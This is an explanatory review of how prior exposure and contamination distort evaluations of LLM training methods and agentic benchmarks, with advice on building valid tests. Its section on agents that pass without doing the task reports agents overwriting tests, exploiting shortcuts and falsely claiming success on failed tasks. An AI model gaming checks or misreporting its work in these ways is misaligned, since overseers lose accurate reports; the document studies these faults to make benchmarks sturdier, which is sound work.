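Scores on MATH-500 rose by 18 to 26 points whatever kind of problem the model was trained on. Training on problems about liars helped almost as much as training on mathematics. But large gains on the logic and puzzle tests required training on the same kind of problem. Yang and colleagues suggest that pre-training included plenty of mathematics, less science, and little logic or puzzle material, but they did not examine the training data.

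Their results fit several explanations. Qwen3 models seem to have memorised parts of MATH-500, and logic training may have made those answers easier to recall. As with ACPBench, all four kinds of training may also have taught the model to finish with a readable answer, since the science scores started between 8% and 11%, well below the guessing rate. The mathematics scores also depend on the set-up. The copy trained on mathematics ended at 66.3% in the training logs, while a model trained only on mathematics scored 82.8% in a separate evaluation in the paper.

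A gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a particular training set taught mathematics. Gains on TextCraft and BabyAI should be read with the same caution, because Xi and colleagues' agents improved on both whichever other environment they were trained in.

### Exposure in agentic benchmarks

An agent's task often has no single answer to memorise, but earlier training can still help. Software documentation explains tools and their options. Game guides describe rules and the best moves. TextCraft, for example, is based on Minecraft, whose recipes players have published for years. Public code repositories contain both the bugs used in a coding benchmark and their fixes. If researchers publish transcripts of agents solving a benchmark, later models may train on complete solutions.

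The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

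OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the task and its fix, and could vary its prompts over 15 turns. A second model judged how much task-specific information the answers contained, and another checked whether GPT-5's prompts had revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three questioned models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks, although OpenAI doesn't report how many.

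The examples show different degrees of exposure. Gemini was given little more than a task's identifier and returned details of the description, the corrected code and its line numbers, so it had almost certainly seen that fix. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code that the fix deleted. Those lines were in the project's earlier source code, so Claude could have learned them there without ever seeing the benchmark.

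Exposure to documentation can matter as much. One task in Django, a web framework, had hidden tests that required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and included it in its solution. Django's public release notes describe the change. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

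Prior knowledge of a project is especially useful when a task's tests are badly designed. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had tests that required details missing from the task description. An agent that remembers the project may pass such a task, while a more capable agent that has never seen the project fails.

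OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solves 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of those passes, and knowledge of the projects may explain others.

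In fine-tuning experiments, the hardest prior exposure to assess is the tool training a released model has already had. Kong and colleagues' starting model could solve many τ²-bench tasks before they trained it, so it had already learned to call tools. Practice with a Python interpreter then raised its score, perhaps by teaching it to act, or perhaps by bringing out customer-service skills from Qwen's own post-training. Starting from a base model reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it, since mid-training can include agent transcripts.

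Earlier post-training can also hide what a method can do. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with RL improved very little under almost every reward tested. A method tested on such a model may look useless because the developer's training has already produced the easy gains.

### Rediscovering a published method

Exposure also changes with time, because each new model trains on more recent text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The target was SDPO, the self-distillation algorithm that Kim and colleagues compared with GRPO. An agent could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to run experiments.

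GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen SDPO, achieved only 15% and 2% of its gain. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better, but their higher scores aren't evidence of greater inventiveness, because they had to remember a method and make it work rather than discover one. Even so, neither fully solved the task. An agent that knows the idea still has to recognise that it applies, implement it and get the experiments right.

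Cutting off the internet doesn't rule out prior exposure, because an agent can still use what it learned from papers in training. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave research agents no internet access, partly because earlier agents may have concentrated too much on existing proposals. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled ones in the literature.

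### What a failed memorisation test leaves open

A model may have been trained on a problem even if it can't complete a truncated version of it. Tu and colleagues describe this completion test as precise but not exhaustive, because it detects text the model can reproduce but can miss overlap in meaning. The training data might have included a translation, a paraphrase or a solution that doesn't quote the problem.

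Qwen3 came out in April 2025, two months after the AIME 2025 exam, so its release date doesn't guarantee that the problems were new to it. The zero result for Qwen3-14B-Base makes verbatim memorisation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that some of the problems or their solutions were in the training data.

The result also depends on how thoroughly the tester probes. OpenAI's probe adapted its questions over 15 turns, and a single fixed prompt would probably have recovered less. Even a thorough probe might have failed to recover the fix for the Django task, although GPT-5.2 knew the one detail that mattered.

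Agentic tasks may contain hardly any text for a model to complete. An ALFWorld instruction, such as to put a bowl on the coffee table, is short and easy to guess, so completing it is weak evidence of prior exposure. Failing to complete it doesn't rule out exposure either, because a model trained on thousands of ALFWorld episodes could know the commands and where objects are usually found without remembering any one task.

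Even a fresh test does not remove every kind of exposure. Each RandomCalculation problem is new, but any language model has already been trained on some arithmetic. Searching the training data would give more direct evidence, and open models such as OLMo allow it, but a search for matching text can miss paraphrases. Most models' training data are not public, so researchers have to rely on experiments that compare methods while holding exposure fixed.

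## Separating the effect of the method from the effect of exposure

Suppose a team trains a Qwen model with a new method, and its score on a customer-service test rises from 40% to 70%. The training helped this model, but the team can't tell whether it would help a model whose earlier training included fewer customer-service conversations. The team has tested only one level of exposure and doesn't know what that level was.

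Let Y(m, e) be the score of a model with exposure e after training with method m. Here m = 1 is the new method and m = 0 is the alternative, such as no further training. An exposed model has e = 1 and a clean one has e = 0. A before-and-after test on one model measures Y(1, e) − Y(0, e) at a single, unknown e. Finding out whether the gain needs the exposure requires the interaction:

[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

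This is the gain on the exposed model minus the gain on the clean one. If it is zero, the method adds the same number of points to both, even if the exposed model scores higher both with and without the method.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Imagine two copies of a model that differ only in whether they met the test's material before. The scores below are invented.

| | Exposed copy | Clean copy |
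|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 | 25 |
| After method A | 70 | 45 |
| After method B | 70 | 30 |

A paper that tested only the exposed copy would report that both methods gain 30 points. On the clean copy, A gains 20 points and B gains 5. With no further training as the baseline, the interaction is 10 points for A and 25 for B, so 25 of B's 30 points depended on exposure. Comparing A directly with B gives (70 − 70) − (45 − 30) = −15, so exposure hid A's 15-point lead.

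The interaction can also reflect a lack of room for improvement. If the exposed copy had started at 85%, no method could have added more than 15 points. Reporting all four scores is therefore better than reporting the interaction alone.

This problem is older than language models. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which tests artificial agents on tasks from animal psychology, points out that researchers who train two agents with different algorithms on different curricula can compare only the two combinations of algorithm and curriculum. With a released language model, the comparison also includes the effects of years of data choices made by other people. There are several kinds of exposure, so a study also has to specify which kind e stands for, and its result applies only to that kind.

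### Six ways to vary exposure

| Design | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Several model families | Whether the gain depends on the starting model | The families differ mainly in exposure |
| Open training data | What a model met before | Researchers can recognise the relevant material |
| Tests newer than the training data | Whether the gain survives without memorised items | The cut-off date is right, and old and new tests are equally hard |
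| Renamed or altered tasks | Whether the gain needs the original names, wording or format | The alteration does not change the difficulty |
| Exposure added to one copy of a model | What a known amount of exposure does | The other copy is clean, and the added material resembles natural exposure |
| Pre-training from scratch | How the whole training history affects the gain | Small models on artificial data behave like large ones |

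Comparing model families is the easiest design, but its results are the hardest to interpret. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL with methods that blend the two. On mathematics, the sequence beat the best blended method from both starting models, by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 22.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers attribute the wider margin to Llama's limited pre-training in mathematical reasoning. SFT supplied the missing knowledge, so RL began with a reward of about 60%, while the blended methods began near zero. This explanation is plausible, but Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, and the Llama average covers only the benchmarks for which every method had a score.

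When training data is open, evaluators can check what a model was exposed to instead of guessing. For example, the *Olmo 3* documentation shows that one RL stage used 30,186 instruction-following prompts, with constraints drawn partly from IFEval. A higher IFEval score after that stage would partly reflect training on the same kinds of instruction, even if no test question appeared in the data. Most overlap checks cover much less. The one in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* covers only the study's own training tasks, so it can't detect exposure from the starting model's earlier training.

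The main difficulty with newer tests is that exams vary from year to year. If a method gains 15 points on an old exam and 5 on a new one, the new exam may be harder to improve on. Running the same method on a model released before both exams would help, because that model can't have memorised either.

Evaluators can calculate the interaction between method and exposure directly by altering a task. In Lv and colleagues' map service, SFT gained 53 points with the original tool names and 43 when a tool was renamed as a random code. RL gained 62 and 64 points in the same two conditions. About 10 points of SFT's gain therefore depended on the familiar names, while none of RL's did. Those names were in the fine-tuning data, but the same calculation works for names that a model learned in pre-training.

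### Adding exposure on purpose

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested all four combinations in the table. They took two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, from 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and trained two copies of each model on another 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For one copy, the first 2 billion tokens also included the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of programming tasks, each repeated five times. They then post-trained both copies on the benchmarks' training questions, using either SFT or GRPO.

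The interaction can be rearranged as the gap between the two copies after post-training minus the gap before it:

[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

Before post-training, the gap between the exposed and unexposed copies was close to zero because training on 23 billion further tokens had masked the leak. After SFT or GRPO, the gap was above 2 points in almost every case, reaching 4 for the smallest model. Post-training therefore helped the exposed copies more, but a contamination check based on the starting models' scores would have missed the leak.

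After SFT, the exposed copies had a larger lead only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also led, by less, on GSMPlus, an altered version of GSM8K, and on HumanEval, another programming test. Kocyigit and Yildirim subtracted the gap on GSMPlus from the gap on GSM8K and found that the difference grew with model size after SFT but shrank with model size after GRPO. They take this as a sign that larger models trained with GRPO turn leaked questions into more general skill. However, remembering the original GSM8K questions might also help with GSMPlus, so HumanEval is better evidence of general skill.

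The effects are also small, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. No one can be sure that the clean copies were clean, because they started from released models pre-trained on undisclosed data.

Exposure to benchmark items has a larger effect when there is more of it and it comes later in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) added three copies of six whole benchmarks to 10,000 clean examples and used the mixture for SFT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after SFT on 15,000 clean examples. SFT on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so a high score alone does not show leakage.

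### Pre-training small models from scratch

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained their own models, so they knew all the data each model had been trained on. The models have 100 million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens, and each was trained on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic problems.

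A program generates a graph of quantities and the operations that connect them, then turns it into a word problem. The same graph can become a problem about animals in a zoo or schools in a city. In one example, the model is told that Evervale City has 22 schools in total and how the numbers of schools in three cities are related, and it has to work out how many public high schools Evervale City has. Problems with more operations are harder. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate step and the final number are right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

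To vary exposure, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models mostly on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data and never had more than two operations. Every model then received the same RL on about 200,000 problems of all difficulties, half of them about schools. With 0% or 0.1% exposure, the models did not learn to solve harder school problems during RL. With 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and the paper reports improvements in pass@128 of up to 60 points.

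The runs used the same method, RL data and test, so the difference must come from pre-training. But half the RL problems were about schools, so the result is about whether RL can teach a subject, rather than whether skill transfers to a subject that RL leaves out. The reward stayed flat in the failed runs, probably because the models produced too few correct solutions for GRPO to reinforce.

The 1% threshold is also specific to this set-up. When school problems made up 0.1% of pre-training but covered all difficulties, RL on zoo problems alone substantially improved performance on school problems. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of pre-training, RL with at most 1% school problems transferred very little, but raising the school share of RL data to 10% improved pass@128 by more than 76 points. The content of the exposure therefore matters as well as its amount. One percent is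 also more than a trace, since it is about 100 million tokens, or one per parameter, if the percentages refer to tokens.

More exposure can make RL more or less useful, depending on how much the model already knows. Another experiment kept RL fixed and varied the share of pre-training problems with 8 to 10 operations. RL helped most when that share was 20%, adding more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. It added little when pre-training had already covered such problems thoroughly.

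Mid-training is another source of exposure, and Zhang and colleagues tested it by dividing a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the main pre-training range. They converted the cost of RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens,

(5/3) · N · r · L

where N is the number of problems, r the number of attempts at each (six) and L the length of an attempt (2,048 tokens). On the hardest problems, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%.

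That advantage depends on the budget and the measure. With 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although spending a fifth of the budget on mid-training still gave the highest pass@1. The budgets in the main comparison may not have been equal, because the paper describes the mid-training-only run as 1 billion tokens and the RL-only run as 100 steps, which its formula converts to about 2.1 billion tokens. Still, the experiment shows that two teams could use the same RL method and get different gains because only one started with a model that had suitable mid-training.

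This much control makes the experiment less realistic. The zoo and school problems share exactly the same structures, unlike a mathematics problem and a customer's request. A broad pre-training corpus contains something related to almost any task, so the 0% condition may never occur in a released model. The problems also don't require the model to act. For an agentic version, researchers could pre-train small models on descriptions of several simulated tools, omitting one tool for some of the models, and then give every model the same RL with all the tools.

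### Making the comparison between methods fair

Most teams can't pre-train their own models, but they can start every method from the same checkpoint and give each the same data and computation. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) does this for two versions of RL that differ in how they group attempts when calculating rewards. Both start from the same Qwen3-8B checkpoint and learn from the same 5,543 recorded attempts in four scaffolds, with the same rewards, settings and number of updates. An extra run checks whether one version does better only because more of its attempts carry a training signal. Matching methods this way ensures that none starts from a better model, but exposure can still help one method more than another, as it helps B in the invented example.

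Giving RL and SFT the same data can conflict with giving them the same computation. In RL, the model makes several attempts at each problem, while in SFT it trains on a finished solution that another model may have spent a lot of computation writing. A report should give the amounts of both data and computation and make clear whether the comparison matched data or computation.

The baseline also has to work properly. Limozin and colleagues traced much of the advantage that several papers had reported for blended methods over SFT followed by RL to two bugs in the software for the SFT baseline. One bug, in the DeepSpeed library, passed only the first part of each batch to the optimiser. The other gave examples the wrong weights when their lengths differed. Fixing both raised the average after SFT from 48.3% to 54.0%. The DeepSpeed bug made the blended methods look better by comparison because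 they ran on other software and were unaffected.

Poorly chosen settings had a similar effect. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced one team's SFT settings, which included a learning rate ten times lower, SFT scored 48.3%, compared with 53.8% with better settings. After the corrections, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on mathematics, and the best blended method, SRFT, averaged 53.2%. On three tests of science and general knowledge, however, SRFT still led, 62.5% to 59.9%.

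Even the score before training can be wrong. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared RL papers and found that most reported much lower scores for their starting models than standardised evaluations had. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. The paper suggests correcting the prompt, the sampling temperature, the output limit and the program that reads the answers, and showing the model a few worked examples. If these changes produce the same gain as training, a better prompt could have supplied everything the method taught.

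Their comparison can't show how much each method gained, because they did not retest the trained models with a better set-up, which might have raised those scores too. A fair test gives each model the best prompt found with the same effort. For an agent, that prompt would include examples of valid tool calls and a clear description of how to finish.

A run that rewards only the answer format helps to show how much of a gain comes from more than learning the format. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.2 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards and 14.5 with format-only rewards. On SynLogic, it gained 41.1 points with correct rewards and none with format-only rewards. An agentic equivalent would reward valid tool calls and ending the task properly, whether or not the task succeeded.

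Random rewards are a useful control, but training on them can still shift a model's behaviour. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a problem with two equally good actions, where an unbiased algorithm should develop no preference. REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, developed none, but GRPO drifted towards the action that the model already favoured. A gain from random rewards may therefore come from this drift, and a run with correct rewards has to improve on the random-reward run to show that the information in the rewards helped. The developers of Olmo 3 used random rewards to check for contamination and saw no gains. This is evidence against contamination but doesn't rule it out, because a model can have seen some test items without GRPO's drift leading it to produce the answers.

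Finally, researchers can overfit to a test that the model has never seen. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that new techniques become suited to a widely used benchmark because researchers keep the ones that raise its score, and it recommends holding back some test items. Results on MATH-500 would overstate the benefit of a method developed on it, even if the model were trained from scratch.

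### Training on the test task

Developers can also train a model for a kind of test without showing it any of the test's questions, for example by adding question-and-answer data to pre-training or by choosing a data mixture based on its benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They consider it legitimate but argue that it makes comparisons between models misleading.

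They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and modelled accuracy as

α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

where C is the computation used in pre-training, c the point at which scores begin to rise, and r the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

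Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. They also recreated the advantage by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which gave those models a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all of the older models removed this lead.

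The advantage of newer models on ARC, a set of school science questions, depended on the format. They had no lead when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability, but they led by 12 points when the same questions listed the options and asked the model to pick one. Memorised questions are therefore an unlikely explanation, and much of the apparent gain in knowledge came from practice at multiple-choice tests.

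Giving every model the same practice makes exposure equally high for all of them instead of removing it. This works if further practice eventually stops helping, so that earlier differences in exposure no longer matter. It suits a choice between starting models that a developer will fine-tune anyway, but is less suitable for judging a post-training method. In the invented example, it would compare A and B only on the exposed copies, where they tie. It would also defeat the purpose of a held-out agentic test, because customer service is no longer out of domain for an agent that has practised it.

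### When only total performance matters

Users may reply that they care how well an agent works, not why. If a method succeeds because the model already knew the tools, the customer still gets the right refund. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this kind of prior exposure to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which left runners better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as an excellent way to train.

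The reply makes sense for a company choosing between finished agents. The company can use its own recent requests, which are unlikely to be in any training data, to test each agent and pick the best. It doesn't need to know how much of the score came from the method and how much from pre-training, because familiarity with refunds or common software will keep helping once the agent is in use.

Memorised test items, by contrast, raise the score on a public benchmark without helping any customer, so total performance on the benchmark becomes a poor guide to total performance on customers' tasks.

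The reply also fails for a developer who wants to use the method on another model. A and B work equally well if that model resembles the exposed copy in the invented example, but B scores 15 points lower than A if it resembles the clean copy, and the developer can't learn this from the published result. A company that plans to replace its order system has a similar problem, since an agent that relied on knowing the old tools may lose much of its advantage with the new ones.

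## Choosing and building the test environments

Most of the decisions that make an agentic evaluation informative come before training starts. A research group with a small budget can't rebuild a model's whole training history, but it can choose what to claim, which environments to use and who sees the results during training.

### The claim and the training record

The group should first write down a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, it could claim that a model trained with method A solves more customer-service tasks than one trained with GRPO, after equal training on the same mathematics problems. "Our method makes better agents" is too vague to test. The group should also specify the kind of novelty the claim covers, such as new tools or a customer who has to answer questions.

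The group then records what it knows about the model's training. A simple table is enough, with a row for each training stage and columns for the test's tasks, answers, tools and subject matter. Each cell holds "yes", "no" or "unknown". For a released Qwen model, most of the pre-training row will be "unknown", and any claim that the test falls outside the model's training has to allow for that. Mehta and colleagues, who trained Surge AI's office agent, could not audit their starting model's pre-training data, so they claim only that their own training excluded the outside benchmarks' tasks and graders. A teacher model needs its own rows, because a student can pick up habits from a teacher's outputs without training on the teacher's data.

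### Several distances from the training

A single held-out test can give the wrong ranking of models. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write and use small tools on 13 types of puzzle from Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate reasoning problems. They tested it on harder puzzles of the same types, on ten types absent from training, and on outside benchmarks with large tables and images. Their model scored 85.2% on the trained types and 79.9% on the unseen ones. ReTool, a model of the same size distilled from a larger one, scored higher on the trained types (92.2%) but lower on the unseen ones (63.2%).

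Training on mathematics gives an agent no practice at relying on a user's replies or taking actions it cannot undo, so each should be required in at least one test environment. τ²-bench's retail tasks cover both, but adding an environment with irreversible actions and no user makes it easier to tell which of the two causes the agent to fail.

The starting model should score neither near zero, where a loss would hardly show, nor near the maximum, where there is little room for a gain. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) ran into both problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which scored 0.0% on their held-out game and 89.7% on their held-out arithmetic task. Training on related tasks brought the scores to 3.3% and 96.0%. Changing the difficulty often helps. Tam and colleagues found that a plain prompt solved 96.8% of an existing benchmark of questions about tables, so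 they lengthened the tables to as many as 5,000 rows.

Adjusting the difficulty can make the starting score misleadingly low. Suppose the starting model solves each task 30% of the time, and the group keeps only the tasks it failed on a first attempt. The recorded starting score is then zero, but the same model would score about 30% on a second attempt without any training. The group should set the difficulty on pilot tasks, discard them, and draw new tasks for the real test.

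### Where new tasks can come from

| Source | Example | Main cost | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | τ²-bench | Running the model | Tasks, answers and published transcripts |
| Recently dated tasks | Software issues filed after the model's release | Constant collecting | The subject, the project and the format |
| Generated tasks | Reasoning Gym | Writing the generator | The rules and the type of task |
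| Synthetic tool environments | Agent World Model | Building and checking databases, tools and graders | The general form of a tool call |
| Invented games or rules | ARC-AGI-3 | Design and trials with people | Conventions shared by many games |
| Private tasks | A company's own work | Staff time for writing and grading | The subject and common software |

Public benchmarks make results comparable, but popular ones can still be flawed. Epoch AI's reviewers looked at eight benchmarks in October 2026. They judged one sound and three flawed, and could not find enough information about the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

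A new version of an old task can show how much prior knowledge matters. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. These figures aren't comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but the model also did better in the sequel relative to top human players, who win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel. Its results in the original therefore don't seem to come only from years of published advice, although much of that advice may also apply to the sequel.

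A program can generate new tasks without limit, which prevents models from relying on memorised answers. Reasoning Gym has more than 100 task generators, with settings such as the number of nodes in a graph. But Stojanovski and colleagues built the library for training as well as testing, so later models may have been trained on it. Its problems also require an answer rather than a series of actions, so they can test the breadth of a model's reasoning but not its skill as an agent.

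With synthetic tool environments, a group can also vary the tools and records. The analyst firm Signal65 generates a fresh environment for each run of its PINNACLE test and keeps the answers outside the agent's reach. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 276 of the 280 agentic jobs, so the strongest models are already close to the maximum score, though a small research model might have plenty of room to improve. Language models can also help write the tasks, which *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) proposes because tests of real work are expensive to develop and keep current. Somebody still has to check that each task has a solution and that the grader accepts it.

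Invented games test whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to explore. The benchmark is no longer hard for the best models. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%, and Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said the model beat the human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels. Agents can therefore do very well in environments that are new to them. The size of Astra's improvement over its predecessors is less clear because, according to the software company MindStudio, Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions.

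Private tasks offer the best protection against memorisation, but they can be expensive. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, as The Decoder reports, an average of $600 each, not counting grading. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* combines a public set of 600 tasks for research with a private set for official scores. A small group can start with its own work, as one researcher at Epoch AI did when he gave AI agents tasks from his job. To keep the tasks private, the group has to run the model on its own machines or trust the provider not to store them.

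### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI later expanded that trial to 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and experiment design. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and made one attempt without help. Epoch's staff graded the output by the standards they apply to human work.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that work by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in October 2026 met an average of 65% of the requirements for each model. They call this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. They had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it prevents direct comparison of averages from different editions.

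The November round included newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own tasks Fable scored 82% and Astra 65%. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

An index that averages over many kinds of task can hide differences in performance between them. Lee split Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

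The 17 points apply to Epoch's kind of work, and other private tasks can rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers in fields such as chip design, finance and law. A company that wants to automate its own work should therefore use its own tasks, while a research group that wants to make a general claim needs private tasks from more than one source.

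### Agents that pass without doing the task

New tasks are of little use if an agent can pass them by accident or by cheating. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call a task valid if an agent can solve it only by using the skill in question, and an outcome check valid if it accepts every attempt that solves the task and no others. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had invalid tasks and seven had invalid outcome checks.

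| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes every impossible request | 38% success without any work |
| SWE-Lancer (software features) | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
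| WebArena | The text check ignores extra material, and a model used as judge accepts empty answers | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

τ-bench deliberately includes impossible requests. A customer might ask to change a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent can therefore pass these requests by doing nothing. One that returned only empty responses scored 38%, while an agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. This fault matters especially for research on mathematics training, which made Kong and colleagues' model use tools less. A model that became more passive could improve on impossible requests while getting worse at all the others. The group should therefore report the two kinds of request separately,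 and pass an agent on an impossible request only if it looked up the relevant record and gave the customer the right explanation.

Correcting a benchmark can change its results a lot. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one attack, the agent makes the database pause by running a SLEEP command. The benchmark counted this attack as a success whenever the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran, which inflated scores by 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues also noticed that agents succeeded at another attack suspiciously often, and found that the agents could reach the target server by a shortcut. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. τ²-bench has needed many repairs too, so a paper should state which release it used.

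Grading errors can also unfairly lower a competing method's scores. When Tam and colleagues fixed grading bugs in two of their baselines, scores on unseen puzzles rose from 40.6% to 55.9% for the first and from 48.7% to 65.1% for the second. Without the fix, their own model would have appeared to lead the second baseline by 31 points instead of 15.

A check also should not rely on the agent's own report. In one analysis of AutomationBench that Zapier cites, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

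Before testing any model, a group can catch many of these faults with four simple programs. One does nothing, one makes random valid tool calls, and one replies with everything in the database. These three should score close to zero. The fourth follows a correct solution written by hand and should score 100%. The final check should also confirm that records the agent had no reason to touch are unchanged, so that an agent fails if it cancels two other orders along with the right one.

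### Simulated customers and live web search

When a language model plays the customer, the score depends on that model as well as the agent. The simulated customer in τ²-bench sometimes makes a fatal error, and such errors may not affect every agent equally. If the customer had a 2% chance of a fatal error in each turn, these errors would cause 11% of six-turn conversations and 22% of 12-turn conversations to fail. A careful agent that asks more questions would then lose more points because of the customer's mistakes.

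The model that simulates the customer, its prompt and its settings must stay the same for every agent. Someone who doesn't know which agent produced each conversation should read a sample and mark the simulated customer's errors. The sample should include successful conversations as well as failed ones, because a customer who reveals too much can make a task easy. Running part of the test with a different model as the customer shows whether an agent has only become good at dealing with one simulator.

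An agent with live web search can find the answers during the test even if its training data never included them. The task files of a public benchmark are often online, sometimes with the correct final state, and the fix for an old software issue is usually in the project's public history. Live pages also change, as the OSWorld tasks show. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the answers out of the agent's reach and freezing the environment when the benchmark comes out.

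The simplest solution is to let the agent search only a saved collection of pages. Surge AI's team dropped 27 of its own 430 tasks because they depended on outside services with usage limits or didn't run the same way each time. If live search is the skill under test, the group should block the benchmark's known addresses. Because people copy benchmarks to other sites, it should also log every query and page, then check whether a successful agent had opened a page with the answer.

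### Keeping the test out of training decisions

Choosing a checkpoint by its test score can inflate the result. Suppose a group saves ten checkpoints, all with a 40% chance of solving each of 100 test tasks. The best of the ten will score about 47% or 48% on average, through luck alone. Choosing a reward, a learning rate or a stopping point by test score has a similar effect.

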